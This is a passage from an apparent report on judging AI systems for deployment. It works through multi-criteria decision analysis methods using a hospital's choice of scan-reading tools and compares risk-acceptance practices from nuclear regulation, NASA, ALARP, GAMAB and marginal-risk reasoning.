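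Published EVPI or EVSI calculations for actual dangerous-capability tests are hard to find, and any that exist have had little influence on the literature above. This is mostly because the inputs are hard to estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that capability tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses, and that evaluators often give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. The first problem leaves the loss and the prior unknown, and the second makes the detection rate lower than it appears. A developer can still do the calculation with rough ranges, which will be enough for some tests. If safeguards are cheap and the possible harm is large, the developer should keep them after a pass under almost any plausible numbers, so it doesn't need the test for that decision.

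## How can safety, benefit, fairness and cost be weighed together?

The heart-attack study could compare its strategies because it expressed every result in one unit, the true positive. A hospital choosing a scan reader wants few missed bleeds, but it also wants radiologists to reach urgent scans sooner, staff to understand why the tool raised a flag, and the tool to work as well for women as for men, all at a price it can afford. Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for choices like this, where no option is best on every criterion. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for British officials, includes a comparison of possible sites for storing nuclear waste. Drug regulators have tried the methods, and Waymo has a list of twelve criteria for releasing its driverless cars.

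The analyst and the decision maker choose the criteria, put them on a common scale, set weights, combine the scores, and check how easily the answer changes. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) explains these steps for the British civil service, with warnings about the ones people get wrong.

### Criteria and scales

Suppose the hospital has narrowed its choice to three tools, A, B and C. It measures safety by the number of bleeds the department would still miss in a year with the tool. It measures benefit by the number of minutes the tool cuts from the average wait before a radiologist opens a scan with a bleed. Transparency has no natural unit, so a panel scores each tool from 0 to 100 on how well it shows the reasons for its flags.

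The analyst puts the other two criteria on the same scale by fixing a worst and a best point for each. For missed bleeds, twenty a year scores 0 and none scores 100. For time saved, none scores 0 and an hour scores 100.

| Tool | Bleeds still missed | Minutes saved | Safety score | Benefit score | Transparency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 24 | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 8 | 54 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
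| C | 5 | 39 | 75 | 65 | 65 |

Scoring in a straight line between the two points assumes that every minute saved is worth the same, which is often untrue. In the Government Analysis Function's fictional example of a crisis call centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds about 10. To find the shape of the value curve, the analyst asks which level is halfway in value between the worst and the best, then does the same for the range on each side of it.

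The criteria should describe what the hospital wants, not one way of getting it. "Hours of staff training" is a poor criterion because training is only one way to reduce missed bleeds, and a tool that needs less of it would score lower even if it missed no more bleeds. It also helps to separate facts from preferences. Radiologists and statisticians can estimate how many bleeds a tool misses, but whoever is responsible for the decision should judge how much a missed bleed matters compared with a long wait. If the same people supply both at once, a panel member who dislikes a tool can mark it down twice, once in the estimates and once in the weights.

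### Swing weights

The Government Analysis Function calls it invalid to set weights by asking people how important safety, benefit and transparency are. In its example, people give safety a very high weight because it matters, even if the safest and least safe options hardly differ.

It recommends swing weighting instead. The managers of the emergency department imagine a tool that scores worst on every criterion: it misses 20 bleeds a year, saves no time and gives no reasons for its flags. The analyst asks which single criterion they would move from worst to best. They choose safety, and the analyst gives that change 100 points. They then judge that cutting the wait by an hour would be worth 60 points and full transparency 40. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for time saved and 0.2 for transparency.

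Under these weights, each missed bleed subtracts 2.5 points (0.5 × 100/20) and each minute saved adds 0.5 (0.3 × 100/60), so the managers would accept one more missed bleed a year in return for cutting the average wait by five minutes. They should say whether they intended that trade, which most people find much easier to argue about than the weights 0.5 and 0.3.

Suppose someone rescales the safety scores to fit the three tools, which miss between 2 and 8 bleeds, so that 2 misses scores 100 and 8 scores 0. A now scores 100 for safety, C 50 and B 0. If the managers keep their weight of 0.5 because safety matters as much to them as before, A gets 74 points overall and B gets 41. On the original scale, as the next calculation shows, B comes out ahead. The evidence about the tools is the same, but the scoring now treats one missed bleed as equivalent to 17 minutes of waiting instead of 5.

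Swing weights prevent this. The safety swing now covers 6 bleeds instead of 20, so its rating drops from 100 to 30, and the weights become 0.23, 0.46 and 0.31. B leads again, by 63 to 60. A weight therefore has no meaning without a range, and a policy statement such as "safety counts for half" settles nothing until someone specifies the range of outcomes on each criterion.

### The weighted sum

The most common way to combine the scores is to multiply each by its weight and add. For A, with the managers' weights:

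0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 45 + 12 + 12 = 69

B gets 71 and C gets 70, so the hospital should buy B. The radiologists do the same exercise and arrive at weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. For them a missed bleed is worth about seven minutes of waiting, not five. Their weights give A 73, C 71 and B 69, the reverse of the managers' ranking.

Sensitivity analysis tests whether changing the weights reverses the ranking. If the hospital raises the weight on safety from 0.5 and shrinks the other two in proportion, A overtakes B at 0.53. No group can state its preferences that precisely, so A and B should be treated as about equally good, and the choice depends on how heavily the hospital weighs a missed bleed. If B had stayed ahead up to a safety weight of 0.8, the managers and radiologists could have chosen B without first agreeing on the weight for safety.

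The scores are uncertain too. Suppose the errors in the three scores each have a standard deviation of 6 points. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 3.7. If they all move together, as they might when all three scores come from the same few hundred scans, it is 6. Both figures are larger than the gaps between the tools, but if the hospital runs every tool on the same scans, some of the error is shared and cancels out when the tools are compared. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026), which calculates the uncertainty in a composite score, recommends that anyone certifying an AI system report the correlations between the components along with the score.

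An ordinary multi-criteria analysis also treats each tool's performance as known. Suppose the hospital has tested A on its own scans but has only the vendor's figures for B, and puts a 10% chance on B missing 20 bleeds a year. If that happened, B's total would be 41 instead of 71, so its average is 0.9 × 71 + 0.1 × 41 = 68, just below A's 69. This averaging is right only if the hospital is indifferent between a certain 68 and a gamble that averages 68. If the managers are averse to gambles, the analyst has to ask them to choose between certainties and lotteries and build the scales from their answers. This is the older and more demanding method in Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book.

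Adding weighted scores assumes that the trade-off between any two criteria does not depend on the third. If a radiologist says that the value of transparency depends on how often the tool is wrong, this assumption may not hold. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts never to ignore such an answer. They can often remove the dependence by redefining the criteria, but if they can't, a plain weighted sum is the wrong formula.

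### Compensation and minimum levels

In a weighted sum, a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another, however bad. B misses four times as many bleeds as A but still scores higher with the managers' weights, because patients wait half an hour less. People will disagree about whether that is reasonable.

Setting a minimum score on a criterion limits how far high scores on other criteria can make up for a low one. If the hospital rules out any tool with a safety score under 70, meaning more than six missed bleeds a year, it eliminates B. C then beats A by 70 to 69 with the managers' weights.

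C could never have won without the minimum level. Its scores lie exactly halfway between those of A and B, so its total does too, whatever the weights. If C had scored one point less on each criterion, it would lose to A or B under every weighting, even though neither beats it on all three criteria. An analyst who tries a thousand weightings and finds that the balanced tool never wins has learned how weighted sums behave, but not whether the tool is a good buy.

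A minimum level can accept a tool that misses six bleeds a year and reject one that misses seven, whatever else they offer. A single year's count is also noisy: by chance alone, a tool that truly misses six a year on average will miss eight or more in about one year out of four. The hospital also has to compare the minimum with its present practice. If its doctors miss nine bleeds a year unaided, present practice scores 55. If B were the only tool on the market, a minimum of 70 would lead the hospital to reject it for missing eight bleeds a year, even though its doctors miss nine without it.

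Some scores for AI systems limit how far good ratings on some criteria can offset a bad rating on another. The Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score* multiplies ratings instead of adding them, and an evaluator who finds one especially serious risk can make the whole score zero by entering a zero. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) sorts values into kinds, treats dignity, justice, autonomy and privacy as limits, and removes options that violate them before adding anything up. I expect most hospitals would want a limit like these for safety, but a veto needs the same care as a weight, since someone still has to decide how much privacy loss counts as a violation.

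### Fairness and cost

Fairness has to be defined before it can be weighed against other criteria. Suppose one tool finds 90% of bleeds in both men and women, while another finds 98% in men and 92% in women. If the hospital scores fairness by the gap between the groups, the equal tool gets the top score. If it scores fairness by the result for the worse-off group, the unequal tool scores higher, and it is hard to argue that the equal tool is fairer to women when it misses more of their bleeds. *On values in fairness optimization with machine learning* argues that putting almost any notion of fairness into practice involves trading off several objectives.

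In their official guidance, regulators in Europe and the United States show little tolerance for any kind of unfairness, but they mostly haven't said which kind of fairness to put first when two conflict. The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky call the result a fairness trap. A hospital that writes down a definition of fairness and a weight for it at least makes its choice explicit. It should also check that it isn't counting the same missed bleeds under both safety and fairness, unless it means to.

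Cost is best left out of the weighted sum. The Government Analysis Function recommends adding up the benefits first and then comparing the total with the cost. Suppose A costs $60,000 a year, C $70,000 and B $90,000. With the managers' weights, moving from A to C gains one point for an extra $10,000, and moving from C to B gains another point for an extra $20,000. Since a missed bleed is worth 2.5 points, the first move costs the equivalent of $25,000 per missed bleed avoided, and the second costs $50,000. The managers can then decide whether they would pay that. Dividing each system's points by its cost would not help them, because the analyst chose the zero on the points scale arbitrarily.

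British government policy is stricter. When public money is at stake, officials may use multi-criteria analysis only to cut a long list of options down to a short one. They have to use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the final choice.

### Other ways to combine the scores

The analytic hierarchy process, or AHP, gets its weights from comparisons in pairs. The managers might answer that safety matters twice as much as benefit, benefit twice as much as transparency, and safety three times as much as transparency. Their answers are inconsistent, because two times two is four. AHP averages out the inconsistency and gives weights of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, with which B beats A by 70.5 to 70.2. Had they said four, the weights would be 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and A would win by 71.4 to 70. (In the full method people compare the options in pairs as well.)

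*Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020), which uses the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) to choose between machine-learning models, argues that repeated comparisons make the weights more consistent and reliable than direct scoring does. The Government Analysis Function is less keen, because AHP tolerates inconsistent answers, with unpredictable consequences, and its standard form doesn't accommodate swing weights. Asking "how much more important is safety than benefit?" therefore still ignores how much the options differ on each, even when the criteria are compared in pairs.

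TOPSIS, which Hwang and Yoon developed in 1981, ranks options by distance. The analyst constructs an imaginary best tool, with A's safety and B's benefit and transparency, and an imaginary worst one, with B's safety and A's benefit and transparency. A tool's score is its distance from the worst divided by the sum of its distances from the worst and the best. With the managers' weights and the unadjusted 0–100 scores, B scores 0.502, C 0.500 and A 0.498. The textbook procedure first divides each column by the square root of the sum of its squares, which widens the gap to 0.53 against 0.47, but a hospital has no obvious reason to make that adjustment.

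Like the weighted sum, TOPSIS lets a strong score on one criterion fully make up for a weak score on another, but because it measures distance, large shortfalls count more than proportionally. A "fuzzy" version is for experts who prefer to answer in words. *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (2025) uses this version, with the analyst converting each rating into a low, a middle and a high value.

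Outranking methods compare options in pairs. In PROMETHEE (Preference Ranking Organization Method for Enrichment of Evaluations), the analyst sets how large a lead must be to count. Suppose a lead of up to 10 points counts for nothing, a lead of 30 or more counts in full, and anything between counts in proportion. A leads B by 30 on safety, so A gets the full safety weight of 0.5. B leads A by 50 on benefit, which adds 0.3 to B's score, and by 10 on transparency, which adds nothing. A therefore beats B by 0.5 to 0.3. The method limits compensation because B's 50-point lead on benefit counts no more than a 30-point lead would.

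In the other two comparisons, C beats A by 0.225 to 0.125 and B beats C by the same margin, so each tool beats one rival and loses to the other. PROMETHEE resolves this cycle by averaging each tool's margins, which puts A first. An outranking method ranks the tools but gives no measure of benefit that the managers could weigh against the price.

The Choquet integral handles criteria that interact by having the analyst set a weight for every group of criteria, instead of one for each criterion. *NN-based Hierarchical Choquet Integrals* (Sebag, 2022) gives the example of buying a house. A central location and good public transport are partly redundant, so together they are worth less than the sum of their separate values. A garage and a road are worth more together than apart.

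The hospital might feel the same about safety and benefit, because a fast tool that misses bleeds and a careful tool that saves no time are both disappointing. Give safety a weight of 0.4, benefit 0.2 and transparency 0.2, but give safety and benefit together 0.8 instead of 0.6. To score a tool, take its lowest score, then add each step up to the next score, multiplied by the weight of the group of criteria that reach it. For A:

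40 × 1 + (60 − 40) × 0.6 + (90 − 60) × 0.4 = 40 + 12 + 12 = 64

Here 0.6 is the weight of safety and transparency together. B gets 68 and C gets 69. With these weights the formula reduces to an ordinary weighted sum with an extra weight of 0.2 on whichever of safety and benefit is lower, so the balanced tool can now win. However, the method needs many weights. Three criteria need six, not counting the full set, which always gets 1, and ten criteria need 1,022. Nobody can answer that many questions sensibly, so in practice analysts allow only a few interactions.

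Another method, VIKOR, combines a tool's total shortfall from the ideal with its largest single shortfall. With the managers' weights and an ideal score of 100 on every criterion, B loses 20 points on safety and A loses 18 on benefit, while C loses at most 12.5 on any criterion.

| Method | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 69 | 71 | 70 | B |
| TOPSIS | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.500 | B |
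| PROMETHEE | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | A |
| Choquet integral | 64 | 68 | 69 | C |
| VIKOR (lowest is best) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.25 | C |

I picked three closely matched tools, so the table overstates how often the methods disagree. When one option is clearly better, the methods usually all rank it first. But options on a final shortlist tend to be closely matched.

Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) run a larger comparison for a medical institution choosing between AI diagnostic tools. They rank ten simulated models on accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost, using the weighted sum, AHP, TOPSIS, VIKOR and PROMETHEE, under four sets of weights meant to reflect realistic settings. They then vary the weights to see how the rankings change under each method. Hospitals could sensibly copy this routine, since a model that stays near the top under all five methods is a safer purchase than one whose high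 rank depends on a particular method. Because the models are simulated, there are no outcomes to show whether a hospital that follows the routine ends up with a better tool. Olabanjo and Honenberger also treat cost as a criterion like the others, contrary to the British advice.

### When an extra option changes the winner

Adding a losing option can change which of the others wins. Suppose three tools are scored on two criteria with equal weights: X (80, 50), Y (70, 65) and Z (60, 40). Many analysts would use min-max scaling, which gives the best option on each criterion 1 and the worst 0. X then scores 1 and 0.4, and Y scores 0.5 and 1, so Y wins with an average of 0.75 to X's 0.70.

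A fourth vendor now offers W (50, 100). This widens the range of the second criterion from 40–65 to 40–100, so Y's 15-point lead over X on it shrinks from 0.6 to 0.25 after rescaling. X's lead on the first criterion shrinks less, from 0.5 to 0.33. X now wins by 0.58 to 0.54, and W comes third with 0.5.

This is called rank reversal, and as with the tidied-up safety scale, it happens because the ranges changed but the weights didn't. If the hospital adjusts the weights to the new ranges, from 0.5 each to 0.38 and 0.62, Y is ahead of X again, by 0.51 to 0.49. W then beats them both with 0.62, because its one strength is on the criterion that now has the larger weight. An easier solution is to set both ends of every scale before seeing the options, as with the 20 missed bleeds. This is especially useful in a public tender, where a vendor who understands the formula could otherwise enter a second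 product that has no chance of winning, just to stretch a scale and help its first.

Even with fixed scales, some methods can change their ranking when an option is added or removed. TOPSIS compares each tool with an imaginary best and worst tool, both built from the options on the list. PROMETHEE scores each tool by averaging its comparisons with the others. In the hospital's example, PROMETHEE ranks A first while B is on the list, but C beats A if B's vendor withdraws.

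### Whether the best option is good enough

All these methods rank the options they are given, so a bad tool can come first if the others are worse. *Trustworthiness evaluation of Large language models using multi-criteria decision making* used expert ratings and a fuzzy version of AHP to compare language models that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-4o came first, but that doesn't show whether it was trustworthy enough for a given job.

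The simplest remedy is to add "do not deploy" to the list of options and score it the same way. Without a tool, the hospital misses nine bleeds a year and saves no time, so this option scores 55 for safety and 0 for benefit. If the panel gives a human reader 100 for transparency, the total with the managers' weights is 47.5. All three tools score well above that. A tool with scores of 30 for safety, 50 for benefit and 40 for transparency might be the best on a weaker shortlist, but its total of 38 would be lower than the total for not deploying. The list should also include the restricted uses described earlier, such as letting the tool only reorder the queue.

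Scoring the status quo can feel artificial, and the 100 for transparency is debatable. The other approach is to compare each option with fixed standards and sort it into a class such as "acceptable", "acceptable with restrictions" or "unacceptable". *Fifty years of multiple criteria decision analysis* (Greco, Słowiński and Wallenius, 2025) lists classifying options as a separate kind of problem from choosing the best one. A go or no-go decision is often closer to classifying, especially for a regulator, who has to judge one product at a time.

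### Who sets the weights

The managers and the radiologists disagree about how much weight to give a missed bleed, and no calculation can settle that. The Department for Communities and Local Government manual notes that scoring and weighting both depend on a judgement about whose preferences count, and that analysts may have to choose between experts, ministers, the public and the people directly affected. It suggests that the informed preferences of people as a whole are a broadly satisfactory standard, but says it can do no more than raise the issue.

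Averaging the two groups' weights would give A 71 points and B 70, so the radiologists' favourite would win by accident. Running the analysis once for each group and showing both results is better, because the hospital would then see that C comes second for both groups, one point behind the managers' favourite and two behind the radiologists'. The hospital may well choose C, and can explain why. The example leaves out the patients' views, and they might give the wait more or less weight than the radiologists do.

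*Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance* works through a case like this with two imaginary diagnostic systems and three groups: clinicians, patient advocates and public health officials. One system uses a lot of patient data and scores 4 out of 4 for accuracy, 2 for privacy and 2 for fairness. The other uses less data and scores 3, 4 and 4. With weights chosen for five clinical settings, the more private system scores higher in all but emergency medicine, where the more accurate one wins by 3.4 to 3.3. The more accurate system scores higher whenever accuracy gets more than two-thirds of the weight.

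The two-thirds threshold depends heavily on rough scores. Each system has the same score for privacy as for fairness, so of the weights the three groups choose, only the one for accuracy affects the result. The scores are only ranks, but the sum treats every step between them as equal. If the step from 3 to 4 in accuracy were worth twice as much as the others, the more accurate system would take the lead when accuracy had half the weight instead of two-thirds. The paper warns about false precision and says that its scores and weights are illustrative.

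European radiologists have been more cautious about single scores. Kemper, Erenstein and colleagues (2024), in *ESR Essentials*, give the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics' recommendations for judging the value of AI tools still in development, and name multi-criteria analysis as one method. They start from a checklist that European agencies use to assess new drugs and devices. It covers nine areas, from safety and clinical effectiveness to ethics and law, and deliberately produces no total score. They also describe RADAR, a scheme of seven levels of evidence. If a tool is unreliable (level 1) or inaccurate (level 2), there is little point in working out its cost-effectiveness (level 6). The levels therefore work like a series of minimum requirements, and a hospital can save effort by stopping at the first failure. As of 2024, nobody had carried out a study designed around RADAR.

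### The French programme for safety-critical AI

The largest attempt to apply these methods to AI in dangerous settings was Confiance.ai, a French government programme for industries such as aviation, transport and defence. According to IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI* page, it involved nearly fifty companies and research groups. It ended in September 2024. CEA-List, one of the institutes involved, reports that the programme produced 120 published documents and more than 60 software components.

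The plan had four steps, which Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, lay out:

1. Arrange the qualities that make a system trustworthy in a tree, with overall trustworthiness at the root and things an engineer can measure at the tips.
2. Choose a measure for each tip.
3. Convert every measure to a scale from 0 (the quality is absent) to 1 (fully satisfied).
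4. Combine the results up the tree.

Building the tree also required judgement. Explainability could have gone under ethics or under interaction with users, and the team describes its placement as arbitrary. In a later review, *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues add that the scores are meaningful only if the developer has defined the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and that these conditions are vague for many AI prototypes. A robustness score of 0.9 for a camera system is of little use if nobody has specified whether it has to work in fog.

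The fourth step, combining the qualities, was the hard one. Mattioli and colleagues reject the weighted sum as a general method because it ignores interactions between the qualities, and they recommend the Choquet integral. In 2023 they described this step as work in progress. *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) uses tropical algebra instead, a kind of arithmetic in which taking the larger or the smaller of two numbers replaces adding them. Taking the smaller number rates a system only as highly as its weakest quality.

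The organisers went back to the weighted sum when they applied this work in a competition. The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* (2025), which covers AI components that help inspect welds, gives performance a weight of 0.3, robustness to blurred or badly lit images 0.25, recognising images too poor to judge 0.2, accurate estimates of uncertainty 0.15, and coping with new types of weld and with gradual changes in the images 0.05 each.

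Some of the design is careful. The organisers anchored the scales to made-up reference entries, so a component that answers "unknown" every time gets about 10 on most criteria and one with about 3% errors gets about 90. Since the anchors don't depend on who enters, a new competitor can't reverse the order of the others. The organisers also set a cost for each outcome. Passing a defective weld costs 3,000 units, rejecting a good one costs 30, and answering "unknown" costs 41 if the weld is defective and 20 if it is good. Correct answers cost a little too, 26.4 for a defective weld and 0.4 for a good one. These costs imply that an ideal component would pass a weld only if the chance of a defect is below about 0.7%, reject it if the chance is above about 41%, and otherwise answer "unknown". Like the hospital's rule, this one has two thresholds, with a person's judgement as the option between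 them.

The protocol has two weaknesses that have come up throughout this report. First, it bases its weights on the relative importance of each quality, although its fixed anchors would have made it easy to ask how much the swing from the lowest to the highest anchor matters. Second, high scores on some qualities can make up for any failure on another. A component that scored zero for recognising images it can't judge would confidently pass welds it couldn't see in a factory, yet with full marks on everything else it would score 80 out of 100.

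The scheme's developers seem to have since moved away from totals. *Introducing RUM* (Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini, 2025) presents a successor framework for AI components in industry and describes many of the framework's new measures as "of non-aggregative nature".

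## How much risk is acceptable, and who has set such limits before?

The hospital ruled out any scan reader that missed more than six bleeds a year, but multi-criteria analysis provides no reason for setting the limit at six. Nuclear regulators and space engineers have spent decades setting limits for rarer and far worse accidents. In risk-informed evaluation, which grew out of that work, a limit fixed in advance is called a **risk acceptance criterion**.

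### Reactors

Until 1975, American nuclear regulators had no systematic estimates of how likely a reactor accident was. Instead, they required every plant to be able to handle a list of accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe, with a safety margin. This approach covers what can go wrong and how bad it would be, but it accounts for likelihood only in the choice of which accidents to list.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999) distinguishes **risk-based** decisions, which rest solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment, from **risk-informed** decisions, which consider those results together with other factors. The Commission does not endorse the risk-based approach, mainly because a risk assessment may leave out accidents that nobody thought of. It still accepts calculations as proof that a plant meets certain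 criteria, such as limits on radiation doses.

The best-known application is the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018 revision). It applies when a reactor's owner wants to change something the licence depends on, for example by testing some valves less often. The owner estimates how much the change would raise two frequencies, and the change has to be acceptable on both. Core damage frequency is how often, per year of operation, an accident would damage the reactor's core. Large early release frequency is how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape before people nearby could get away.

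| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Increase in large early release frequency, per reactor-year | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 | Considers the change, normally without asking for the plant's total |
| Up to 1 in 100,000 | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for releases |
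| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 | Would not normally consider it |

Suppose a plant's total core damage frequency is 95 in a million per year, and the owner proposes a change that adds 4 in a million. The new total is 99, which is under the limit of 100, so the NRC can consider the change. A second change of the same size would raise the total to 103, and the NRC would normally reject it.

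These limits come from safety goals the NRC adopted in 1986, under which a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks the public faces. Radiation deaths are harder to estimate than core damage, so the NRC uses the two frequencies as substitutes.

Keeping any increase in risk small is only one of the guide's five principles. The change must also comply with existing regulations (unless the owner is asking for an exemption), keep enough safety margin, and come with a plan for monitoring its effects. The fifth principle is **defence in depth**, which means having several successive layers of protection. A reactor has a design that avoids problems, systems that protect the core if problems occur, a containment building, and emergency plans for the people outside. The NRC assesses these layers separately because they protect against failures that nobody foresaw, which a risk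 estimate cannot include. It could therefore refuse a proposal that badly weakened one layer, even if the calculated risk hardly rose.

The NRC describes three sources of uncertainty in the estimates. The first is the failure rate of each component, for which analysts use the average over the plausible values. The second is how to model some things, such as how operators behave under stress. Experts disagree about these models, so the owner has to show that reasonable alternatives would not change the answer much. The third is completeness, since the analysis may leave out some risks and nobody can calculate how large they are.

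For these reasons, the NRC treats the boundaries in the table as approximate, and its reviewers examine an application more closely the nearer it comes to one. An owner whose result is slightly over a boundary can argue that the calculation was pessimistic, while an owner whose result is under it may still have to address effects that the calculation leaves out, such as extra work for the operators. Where uncertainty is high, the NRC expects the owner to introduce the change in phases.

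Where owners may approve certain changes themselves, however, they must treat the limits as firm and go to the NRC if they exceed them. Developers of general-purpose AI models mostly approve their own releases, so this stricter rule suits them better. Flexible limits are reasonable when an independent reviewer applies them, but a company judging its own product will usually find a reason to call its risk estimate pessimistic.

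In August 2026, NRC staff held a public meeting on a proposed rule that would make more of the agency's existing reactor regulations risk-informed (NRC, 2026).

### Space missions

Reactor owners usually ask about one change at a time, while engineers planning a space mission must choose among many designs. Dezfuli, Stamatelatos and colleagues wrote the *NASA Risk-Informed Decision Making Handbook* (2010) for these choices, which set the direction of a project. NASA describes the process as deliberation that draws on diverse performance measures, only some of which come from risk models.

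The current *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) recommends setting two levels of performance for an objective: a requirement and a more ambitious goal. Each gets a **risk tolerance level**, the highest acceptable probability of missing it. A risk is acceptable if the design stays within both tolerances, marginal if it stays within only the requirement's tolerance, and unacceptable if it is too likely to miss the requirement.

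The hospital could use this scheme for its three scan readers. Its doctors miss nine bleeds a year without a tool, so it might require a tool to miss no more than nine, allowing a 5% chance that the true figure is higher. It might also set a goal of no more than five, allowing a 25% chance that the true figure is higher.

| Tool | Chance of missing more than 9 a year | Chance of missing more than 5 a year | Classification |
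|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | Acceptable |
| B | 10% | 95% | Unacceptable |
| C | 4% | 40% | Marginal |

The best guess is that B would miss eight bleeds, which would meet the requirement, but the 10% chance that it would miss 20 rules it out. NASA requires a unit that accepts a marginal risk to report it to the level above. That would also be a sensible rule for a department that wanted to buy C.

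The second volume of the handbook works through an imaginary mission to put a nuclear reactor on another planet. NASA wants the reactor to produce 150 kilowatts, cost no more than $1.2 billion and launch within 60 months, with no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating the planet. Its tolerance for technical failure is medium because the mission is pioneering. Its tolerance for cost and schedule overruns is low. Its tolerance for risks to public safety is very low because even a harmless release of radiation would cause a political backlash.

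Two kinds of fuel, two suppliers, three ways to launch and assemble the reactor, and two classes of rocket make 24 combinations. The analysts first rule out those that cannot work or look very doubtful, such as a very heavy reactor on a medium rocket. For the rest, they estimate a range of outcomes on each measure and look for designs that stay within every tolerance.

To compare the remaining designs fairly, analysts can hold the risk constant. If two designs each have a 10% chance of exceeding their budgets, and one budget is $1.1 billion and the other $1.3 billion, the first is cheaper at equal risk. Without a common risk level, a team could make its design look cheap by quoting an optimistic figure. The method needs no weights, and a low price can't make up for an unacceptable chance of contamination. It needs a range of outcomes for every measure, although NASA's engineers also use a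 version with verbal ratings when data are scarce.

### An absolute limit

The NRC, NASA and US aviation all set some limits in absolute terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that in US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, an annual risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

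The best argument for using such a limit for AI is that it doesn't loosen when competitors take more risks. Someone other than the developer can also set it, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. But the limit needs a sensible unit. If a model handled a billion conversations a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow one every day. A yearly limit for all of society avoids this, though someone has to divide it among the developers.

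It is also hard to show that a model meets the limit. Engineers can't fly an aircraft for a billion hours to check its failure rate, so they calculate it from the known failure rates of its parts. A learned model has no such parts, and most developers have therefore used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will require stronger safeguards. However, capability tests don't measure risk. A strict limit that is hard to check also tempts developers to adjust their assumptions until the estimated risk is low enough.

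Rough estimates can still settle some cases. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the experts' estimates run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, the model exceeds the limit whichever expert is right.

### As low as reasonably practicable

If a plant's risk falls between the two British figures, its operator has to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). British practice applies this test in favour of safety, because an operator can refuse a safeguard only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

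Suppose the hospital would pay $50,000 to avoid one missed bleed, and a second reading of night-time scans would cost $60,000 a year and prevent one such miss a year. The second reading fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if its regulator counts a cost of up to three times the benefit as proportionate, the hospital has to pay for the second reading.

ALARP suits AI in one respect, because a developer can apply it without knowing the total risk, as long as they know how much a particular safeguard would reduce it. The duty also grows as better safeguards appear, so protections that are good enough now might not be in a few months.

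However, the effect of a safeguard on an AI model is often unclear. According to *Open Problems*, removing dangerous material from the training data may keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects, but it does little about simpler tendencies such as toxic language. In one public competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on safeguarded models from leading companies. Practicability is also easy to dispute, since a company racing its competitors can call any delay impracticable. British operators have to convince a regulator and reduce risk below an upper limit, whatever it costs. Without that limit, ALARP would permit any risk that was expensive enough to reduce.

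### No worse than what it replaces

Some European transport regulation requires a new system to be, overall, at least as good as the existing state of the art, a rule known by its French initials, GAMAB. The rule suits an AI system that takes over an existing job, such as driving, because the public already lives with the present level of risk, data on that risk usually exist, and the rule allows an improvement even if it is imperfect.

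The result depends on what counts as the present level. Human drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a driverless car might beat the average without beating a sober driver in a new one. A lower death rate per mile can also still mean more deaths. Suppose human drivers cause 10 deaths in a billion miles and driverless cars would cause 8. If cheap rides replace all that driving and increase the distance travelled by half, deaths rise from 10 to 12. Because the rule concerns the overall level, it could also allow fewer deaths among passengers to make up for more among cyclists.

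GAMAB, the rule that a new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces, works well for cars and scan readers but poorly for general-purpose models, which don't replace any one thing. The same model may tutor children, write software and answer questions about chemistry, and each use has a different baseline.

### Marginal risk

Many developers of such models instead consider **marginal risk**, the difference in risk from a chosen baseline, which is often what people can already do with other models. The case for this is strong when a single developer is deciding alone. If three other models already give an attacker the same help, withholding a fourth prevents no harm and denies honest users a useful product. The developer's expected-value calculation should count only the harm its own decision changes.

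A limit on added risk can let total risk keep growing, because the baseline moves with each release. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1%, and every developer may release a model that raises it by up to a tenth of its current level. After ten releases that each raise it by the full tenth, the chance is about 2.6%, though every release stayed within the limit. *Open Problems* calls this the "boiling frog" dynamic. It also finds that developers choose different baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at some earlier time, their own previous model, and competitors' models. If two companies use each other's models as baselines, each could justify a release by pointing to the other's.

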